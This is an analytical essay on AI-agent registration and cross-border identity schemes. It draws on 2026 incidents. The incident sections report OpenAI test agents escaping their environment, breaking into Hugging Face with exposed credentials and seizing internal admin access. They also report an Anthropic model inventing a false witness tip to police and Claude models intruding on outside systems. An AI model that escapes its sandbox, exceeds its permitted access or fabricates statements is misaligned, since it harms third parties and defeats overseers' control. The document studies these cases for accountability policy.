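Chip cards pushed fraudsters towards online purchases, where the chip gave no protection. If services were liable only for agents that identify themselves, fraudsters would likewise move to ordinary logged-in sessions. Services should therefore have to confirm large or irreversible actions with the customer in every session, including those that appear to be run by a human.

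## What registration would have changed in incidents of 2026

A duty to check agents can work only if the agent passes a point where someone can check it, and in several of the best-known incidents of 2026 the agent did not. Registration might have prevented the harm, helped someone discover it sooner, or only identified the agent's operator sooner, and victims would value these outcomes very differently.

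### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for material related to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, found that about 700 agents took part.

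OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own notice make it possible to follow how the two companies worked out who was responsible.

- 11 to 13 July: The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announces that an autonomous agent system carried out an intrusion, which the company has stopped and reported to law enforcement. The company has analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but doesn't know which model the attacker used, and it names no operator.
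- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wants to know whether the intrusion affected its data.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nobody connects this with Hugging Face yet.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server has turned up in its own investigation.
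- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) announces that the agents were its own.

Identification therefore took a week from the end of the intrusion, and it depended on OpenAI investigating its own systems and coming forward.

OpenAI's agents would probably not have had to register. They were internal, and most ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so neither the EU database nor the AI AGENT Act, introduced on the day of OpenAI's announcement, would have covered them. New York's register, which opens in 2027, would give Hugging Face a contact at OpenAI, but the two companies were already in touch on 17 July.

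A rule covering a laboratory's internal agents might have produced a misleading entry. OpenAI had not given the test environment direct internet access, so an honest entry would have listed these agents as unable to reach the internet. Anyone searching the register for the attacker would have ruled them out.

A check at Hugging Face would not have stopped the agents either. They used login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, so their first requests seemed to come from those users. Many of the platform's ordinary visitors are presumably programs too, so a request without an agent identifier would not have stood out. Once the agents could run commands on Hugging Face's machines, they no longer had to pass a check meant for visitors.

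Better identification could have helped with attribution. OpenAI could sign all traffic as it leaves its research network, whether or not the agent cooperates. On 26 May, some of its agents went online through a gateway that OpenAI ran and used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if the gateway had signed those requests and Hugging Face had noticed the misuse, Hugging Face could have complained to OpenAI more than six weeks before the attack. In July the agents left by a route that OpenAI had not opened for them, so the attack traffic might well have been unsigned.

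Faster attribution would have helped even after the intrusion. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. If Hugging Face had been able to call OpenAI as soon as it discovered the attack, OpenAI could probably have stopped the tests before then. Knowing who operates an agent also lets people hold the operator responsible. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack.

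However, OpenAI had already received warnings without a register. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but said the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut that system down, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. A registered emergency contact would have helped only if that person had the authority to stop the agents and was willing to use it.

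An identity check might have helped Hugging Face's defenders more than it would have hindered the attackers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. If providers had verified Hugging Face in advance, it could have had such access during the attack.

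### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, but it had made this up. According to ABC News, Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

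The police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached a detective, and the police have not explained why it was marked as spam.

Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out sending forms. Whether such an agent would have to register depends on the threshold. The EU's list of high-risk uses wouldn't cover it, and a police tip page is not a large platform under the AI AGENT Act. A threshold based on filing official documents might cover it, if a tip to the police counts as one. But Anthropic apparently didn't expect its agent to file anything, so it might not have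 realised the rule applied.

If the police had checked form submissions for agents and this agent had signed its requests, the check would have shown that Anthropic's software was sending the tip, but not that the tip was false. The signature would look the same if a real witness had asked an assistant to fill in the form.

A record of delegation would have been more useful, because it could have shown that the agent was working for Anthropic on a test and that no witness had asked it to contact the police. The form could then have rejected the tip automatically. If the agent had been acting for a person, the form could have asked that person to confirm the statement before sending it.

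This would have worked only if the agent had presented its credentials. The police could try to catch agents that present none by making everyone prove they are human or give a name, but a frightened witness might then not write at all. Checking credentials only when an agent offers them lets witnesses stay anonymous but misses agents that offer none.

Registration would have prevented little harm in this case, because the spam filter had already kept the tip from investigators. The larger benefit would have been earlier discovery. If the form had automatically sent a receipt to the operator's registered contact, Anthropic could have learned of the mistake that night. But someone would have had to read the receipt, and a company whose agents visit thousands of pages might receive many of them.

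A receipt would not have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its call to the police. That would have required a reporting deadline, which lawmakers can impose without a register. The most direct way to prevent a repeat was to restrict the agents themselves. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes other cases on government websites.

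### Careless operators and unaware ones

Anthropic carelessly wrote instructions that left out forms, and for the next 72 days it did not know what its agent had done. OpenAI missed warnings and did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. These failings call for different remedies.

A careless operator could have found the problem in advance but didn't check carefully enough. Registration can give it a reason to be more careful, because complaints will name it and a regulator can require certain precautions for registration. A company that expects the police to know within a minute whose agent sent a false tip will probably think harder about the instructions it gives its agents. Large AI companies already have reputations to protect, so the effect may be greater on small firms that nobody would otherwise trace.

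An operator who doesn't know what its agents are doing mainly needs to be told. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

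Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case, a January intrusion, only in August, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

An identifier that led back to Anthropic could have let the January victim complain within days, if the victim had noticed the intrusion. But operators see little reason to put a real identifier on traffic that is supposed to stay inside a simulation. An outside company had built the tests, so a victim who traced the connection might have reached that company first. To cover mistakes like this, operators would have to identify test traffic even when they are certain it cannot leave the test environment.

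Hugging Face was also better placed to use a register than the Philadelphia police. It noticed its intruder and would have used a registered contact immediately. The police did not know that a machine had written to them, so a name in a register would have gone unused unless the form had looked it up automatically.

### Attackers who will not register

The third test is much harder for registration to pass. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more attacks by people using AI agents since September. The attackers combine software originally written to test an organisation's defences with either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that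 criminals and state-sponsored groups use the tool.

A broad enough law would require these people to register, but they would ignore it. They are already committing more serious offences, so a fine for failing to register would add almost nothing to their risk. Any who did register would probably use a false or stolen name.

The identifiers proposed by Chan and colleagues would not help much either, because people who run their own agents can leave them out, even when using a commercial model. The attack software would typically run on a machine the attacker controls and query the model for what to do next. The provider sees those queries, but the victim receives traffic only from the attacker's machine.

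Providers can still make illegal resale harder. A know-your-customer check at sign-up might stop a reseller who needs hundreds of accounts, and a provider that recognises an attack in its logs can close the account behind it. These measures would prevent some attacks, at least until the attackers switched to an open model. But they depend on providers checking their customers, not on a public register of agents.

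According to Martin, the NCSC believes that ordinary good security practice can prevent nearly every attack it has seen. Attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more persistently than before. A company with a limited budget would therefore gain more from closing old accounts and installing updates than from checking agents' registrations.

### Treating unregistered agents with more caution

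Supporters of registration can reply that a register is useful even if hostile operators don't sign up. If honest agents register, services can be more careful with the rest, for example by slowing them down, giving them read-only access, or asking for a person's confirmation. Chan and colleagues' idea of giving agents with an ID a faster route into a website works this way.

The argument depends heavily on how many honest agents register. Suppose a service receives 10,000 visits from agents in a month, of which 100 are attacks, and no attacker is registered. If only 20% of the honest agents have registered, then 7,920 honest visits come from unregistered agents. The share of unregistered visits that are attacks is

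100 / (7,920 + 100) ≈ 1.2%.

That is hardly more than the 1% among all visits, so the lack of a registration reveals almost nothing. If 98% of the honest agents have registered, only 198 honest visits remain in the unregistered group, and the share becomes

100 / (198 + 100) ≈ 34%.

Extra checks would then be easy to justify, even though two thirds of the visits they delayed would be legitimate. Registration is far below that level today, so a service that adopted strict rules now would mostly inconvenience hobbyists and small companies.

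The service also has to recognise agents that don't declare themselves, or an attacker's agent can pass as a person. This may be feasible for now, because the NCSC finds current attack tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier. But a service that can spot an attack by its behaviour can block it without consulting a register. Registration would be more useful for deciding what to do about honest agents that behave like attackers, such as one run by a security firm that the service has hired to look for weaknesses.

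Registration must be difficult enough that attackers can't obtain it quickly. A register that accepts any operator's own declaration, as the AI AGENT Act would allow, gives services little reason to trust the agents on it. Stricter entry checks would make registration more informative, but they would also keep out some honest operators, whom services would then treat with suspicion. Even a strict register can't rule out the use of stolen credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used genuine credentials, so services would still need to limit what registered agents can do.

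Finally, the service has to check agents everywhere they can connect. A shop may inspect each agent at its checkout but still have an old, forgotten connection to its customer database that is unprotected and has no registration check. The NCSC warns that an attacker using AI can find that kind of opening in minutes.

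## Registration across borders

Checking an agent's registration gets harder when the agent, its principal and the service are in different countries. Suppose a woman in Tallinn asks an agent to buy headphones for up to €80 from a Chinese marketplace. An American company provides the agent and runs it on servers in Ireland. As of 5 December 2026, nobody in any of the four countries would have to register the agent for this purchase. If the pending schemes took effect, the agent could have to be listed in several registers.

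| Register | Who would file | What it would ask for | Does it cover the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | The shopper | A link between her and the code | Yes, if she chooses to register |
| FTC register under the AI AGENT Act | The American provider | Terms the FTC has yet to write | The provider is probably registered anyway, because of its US customers |
| EU database | The American provider | Purpose and description of the product | No, because shopping isn't a high-risk use |
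| China's identity codes and planned platform | Someone acting for the agent | Developer, protocols, capabilities, compliance certificates | Only if China makes the codes compulsory for foreign agents |

The entries would describe different things. Estonia would register the shopper's software in general, and the FTC would register the company. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, describe Chinese standards projects that would identify both an agent's software package and each running instance. A marketplace that received all three identifiers would still need a signed statement that they belonged to the same order. Cancellation would also be a problem, because if the shopper withdrew the agent's authority in Estonia at noon, the marketplace could still accept an order at 12:05 based on the valid Chinese credential.

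Otsuka and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore. They doubt that harmonisation can resolve conflicts between them, because the jurisdictions disagree about what identity rules are for. They warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may break China's labelling rules, but this example is weak because a provider could usually comply with both by adding two labels. Jurisdictions do disagree about purpose, however. Estonia wants to distinguish a person's own actions from those of her agent and trace the agent's actions to her, according to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026). The US bill is meant to promote competition, and China's platform would partly serve as a directory.

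Otsuka and colleagues find that when a service receives an agent from another organisation, it typically has no reason to trust the issuer of the agent's credential and no common format for reading the agent's permissions. Governments or companies could address these problems with a single international register, linked registries, mutual recognition or private lists.

### A single international register

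Aircraft finance already has an international registry. Under the Cape Town Convention, a company in Dublin has run this online register of financial claims on aircraft since 2006, under the supervision of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. More than 80 countries have joined, including the United States and China. A bank in Shanghai can look up an aircraft's serial number and see whether an American lender has an earlier claim.

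Lenders use the register of claims on aircraft because a registered claim generally takes priority over a later one and an aircraft keeps its serial number for life. Agents have no such number, and registering them would give their operators no comparable right. An international register of agents would also need a treaty, an operator, funding and a common definition of an agent. Even if it listed only providers, governments would have to agree on who could remove a provider and on what grounds.

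### Linked registries

Many accredited issuers around the world give companies identifiers in one format, the legal entity identifier (LEI). They check each company's details against official records and publish them in an open database. The G20 backed the LEI after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 and regulators struggled to work out which firms were exposed to which parts of the group. The foundation GLEIF has overseen the LEI since 2014, and a committee of public authorities supervises the system.

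Well over two million entities have an LEI. The number roughly doubled in 2017, as firms prepared for an EU rule that stopped investment firms from trading for companies without one. But a 2019 review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, found uptake was low outside securities and derivatives markets. Many companies also let their codes lapse when they no longer need them for trading, so the details on record may go out of date.

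An LEI is public, so quoting one does not prove identity. The newer verifiable LEI adds signed credentials. GLEIF authorises an issuer, which signs a credential for the company, and the company can then sign credentials for people such as its finance director. GLEIF's proposed mandate credentials would extend this chain to a company's agents. In the headphones example, the marketplace could use this system to identify only the agent's provider.

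*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes linked registries for the agents themselves. It is an individual's internet draft, not a standard. The version of 29 April 2026 was due to expire on 31 October. The previous version had no sponsoring area director, according to the IETF's record, and Drake has since changed the draft's intended status from standards track to experimental.

The draft copies the domain name system, with a governance authority that sets the rules, registry operators that keep the databases, and competing registrars that enrol agents. For the agent in Ireland, registration in the shared global database would work like this:

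1. The agent proves to a registrar that it holds a key stored in the server's security chip.
2. The registrar asks the registry operator whether that chip already supports another identity.
3. If it doesn't, the operator records the agent under a permanent number.
4. The registrar issues a signed token, which the Chinese marketplace can verify with ordinary login software.

Drake leaves the country out of the identifier because agents work across borders and their legal position can change. A separate signed claim can state which jurisdiction applies. This is sensible because the shopper could move to Finland without needing a new number for her agent. But the draft makes the human operator's contact address optional and allows agents with no human operator. The marketplace could therefore receive a valid token and have nobody to complain to, which would defeat Estonia's purpose.

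The security chip is meant to make fake identities expensive, since each chip can support only one identity in a database. Drake says this makes large-scale fraud "economically infeasible." But at $50 for a USB security key, 1,000 identities would cost $50,000, which might deter a spammer but not a gang stealing millions. The rule also works poorly for cloud computing. If one Irish server ran agents for 500 customers, only one of them could use the server's chip. The rest would need other hardware or have to accept a lower level of trust, and the lowest level requires no hardware.

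The global database can't open until somebody sets up a governance authority, and the draft doesn't set one up. In the meantime, any organisation with a web domain could issue identities under its own name, but the draft would require it to deposit its data with that same authority.

Linked registries also expose every member to the failures of the weakest one. In 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created a false certificate for Google. Someone then used it to spy on users in Iran, whose browsers accepted DigiNotar's certificates as they did any other issuer's. Browser makers removed the company from their lists of trusted issuers, and it went bankrupt within weeks. An agent registry would need an equally fast way to expel a careless registrar, and a plan for the legitimate agents it had registered.

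### Mutual recognition in the EU

Countries can keep separate registers and accept each other's entries. The EU has tried this for people under eIDAS, its 2014 regulation on electronic identification. If an Estonian wants to use a Portuguese public service, the Portuguese site can send her to Estonia's login system. She logs in with her Estonian ID card, and Estonia returns her name, date of birth, an identifier and a level of assurance, which shows how reliably it has checked her identity.

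EU governments choose whether to submit their identity schemes, and other member states review them first. Since September 2018, public bodies whose services require a "substantial" or "high" level of assurance have had to recognise accepted foreign schemes that meet it. A government can be liable if it negligently assigns identity data to the wrong person. This liability gives foreign services a reason to trust the issuer that is generally missing for AI agents' credentials.

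Coverage grew slowly. When the European Commission evaluated the system in 2021, only 14 member states had a recognised scheme, and these were available to 59% of EU residents. Only 14% of key public service providers accepted logins from abroad. If these two figures were independent, a randomly chosen resident could have logged in to a randomly chosen provider about

0.59 × 0.14 ≈ 8%

of the time. More countries have joined since. But services can still find it hard to match a foreign visitor to their own records, because two people may share a name and date of birth, and some countries' identifiers change. The 2014 rules also didn't require private companies to accept foreign identities.

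A 2024 revision requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Banks and some other private services will have to accept it, as will very large online platforms when a user asks to log in with it. This is relevant to the headphones example because the EU has designated AliExpress, Temu and Shein as very large platforms. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the wallet is designed for citizens, although its cryptography could be extended to authorise agents. The EU would have to add a credential that allows a particular agent to spend €80 for a particular person, and define what a platform must do when it receives one.

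Estonia hopes to influence such rules, and in the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal*, the prime minister says that the country can shape one of the standards of the next digital age. EU recognition is the most realistic route for its agent codes, since the reviews, liability rules and supervisory bodies already exist. Recognition would probably take years, because even the identity rules began to apply only four years after the EU adopted them. Other governments would also have to be satisfied with the security of a code that Cybernetica has criticised in Estonia.

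### Private global lists

A card network's list of approved agents can reach merchants in many countries without a treaty. If the marketplace and the shopper's bank both use the same network, that network's approval of the agent might be enough for this purchase. But rival lists may not be compatible, a risk Chan compares to the difficulty of moving a business's profile from Google Maps to Yelp.

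Private lists are also subject to politics. In March 2022, Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations after the invasion of Ukraine, and their cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad. A Chinese marketplace that relied only on American companies to tell it which agents to trust would face a similar risk. China's large technology companies could build their own list, and global providers would then have to qualify for both.

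### Registering in the laxest country

If countries recognize each other's agent registrations, operators have a reason to look for the easiest registry. Shipowners already do this. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register almost half the world's shipping by carrying capacity, though most of the owners are based elsewhere. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but countries have never agreed on what that means.

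Moving an agent's registration would be even easier. Suppose one country registered any agent for $10 without checking who operated it, and every other country had to accept the entry. Fraudsters would register there first, and honest registries would lose business if they kept up expensive checks. Estonia's September plan would have admitted e-residents, who may live anywhere. Estonia checks applicants for e-residency, but a less careful country could offer a similar scheme without the checks.

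Port inspection offers a better model than the genuine link. Under an agreement among European and North Atlantic countries, port inspectors check foreign ships of any flag, and consider the flag's safety record when deciding which ships to inspect more often. A marketplace could likewise ask for extra confirmation from agents whose registry has a history of false entries. This would require published figures on each registry's errors and a way for new registries to build a record.

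Differing definitions make blanket recognition even harder. Drake's definition of an autonomous entity includes robots and connected devices with some independence, while Estonia's code is for software acting for a person. A country that agreed to accept every "registered agent" might end up giving delivery robots access to its tax portal. It would be safer to recognise individual facts, such as that a registry has verified a company's identity or that a credential is still valid.

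### Moving the data

The domain name system shows how privacy law can change a register. Until 2018, anyone could usually look up the name and address of a domain's owner. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, registrars hid most of these details, and investigators had to ask for them case by case. An agent registry that published who its agents act for would run into the same problem.

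The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside the EU. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for failing to ensure that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it. An agent code that can be traced to the shopper is personal data too. The GDPR allows occasional transfers that are necessary to fulfil a contract with the person, which could cover the details needed to deliver her headphones. Copying the whole Estonian register to China every night would be much harder to justify. Registries should therefore answer queries about single transactions instead of exchanging databases.

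China's rules also treat the data for one purchase differently from a whole register. Since March 2024, companies have been able to export the personal data needed for a cross-border purchase without going through the usual procedures. But Chinese law forbids organisations from giving personal data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If the agent defrauded somebody, the marketplace might hold the best evidence but be unable to give it directly to Estonian investigators.

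The Irish servers would also complicate an American investigation. In 2013, US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and the company fought the demand up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the case in 2018 with a law requiring American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. The GDPR, however, restricts transfers ordered by foreign courts unless an international agreement covers them. The American provider could therefore face a US order to disclose the shopper's records when EU law arguably forbids it.

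### Distrust and trade rules

Governments would also worry about what a rival could learn from a shared register. Entries showing which hospitals or power companies use which agents would help an attacker choose a target. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that give China access to bulk sensitive data on Americans, so a register that copied Americans' details to China might be illegal.

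The Chinese or American government could also misuse its power to revoke registrations, for example by removing a provider from the other country during a trade dispute and calling it a security measure. If every linked registry had to apply the removal automatically, one government could shut that provider out of the whole system. Services should learn about a foreign revocation at once, but their own national authorities should decide whether they have to follow it. Revocations for stolen keys should be an exception and apply everywhere, because a thief could use the key to sign credentials.

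Trade law limits discrimination against foreign suppliers but allows exceptions. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a country that has opened a sector without conditions must treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own. A rule that let domestic suppliers declare their own compliance but required foreign ones to undergo a year of tests could breach this obligation. Countries can still defend rules needed to prevent fraud or protect privacy, if they don't apply them in an arbitrary or unjustifiably discriminatory way.

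In 2005, the United States lost part of a WTO case that Antigua brought against its limits on online gambling. It defended the limits as protecting public morals, but couldn't show that it applied them equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. The agreement at issue, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, also lets a country recognise another's certificates, but that country must give others an adequate chance to show that theirs deserve recognition too. An EU arrangement to recognise American certificates for AI agents would therefore have to let other countries, such as Vietnam, apply for the same recognition. Enforcement is weak because the WTO's appeals body has had no members since late 2020, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

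### Arrangements within reach

International bodies have worked more on legal groundwork than on agent registries. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a model law in 2022 under which countries would recognise foreign electronic identification of equivalent reliability. Its 2024 model law on automated contracting helps decide who is treated as having acted when software makes a contract. Both bind only countries that enact them, and neither creates a register. The Singapore Consensus had contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, but Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

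An exchange of public keys seems the most that the United States and China could realistically agree on soon. Both already take part in a directory, run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), of the public keys used to check the signatures on passport chips. A border officer in Beijing can confirm that an American passport is genuine, and China can still refuse the traveller. Agent registries could publish their keys and lists of cancelled credentials in the same way, without agreeing on what an agent is or revealing any principal's name.

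Before selling the headphones, the marketplace would verify the American provider's credential against the directory and ask an Estonian or EU service whether the shopper's permission covered an €80 purchase. The service could answer yes or no if the agent had presented a credential linked to her permission. The marketplace would receive only the details it needed for the sale and delivery, and it could still refuse the agent.

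Tracing a fraud would remain slow, because the marketplace would usually need the authorities' help to learn who was behind the agent. A 2013 review for the US president found that foreign requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. Stopping the agent could be faster. Parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime already maintain contacts who are available around the clock. China isn't a party, but the registries could agree on a similar system, in which each would pass urgent complaints to the provider within an hour. The provider could then pause the agent while the courts decided whether to release the shopper's name.
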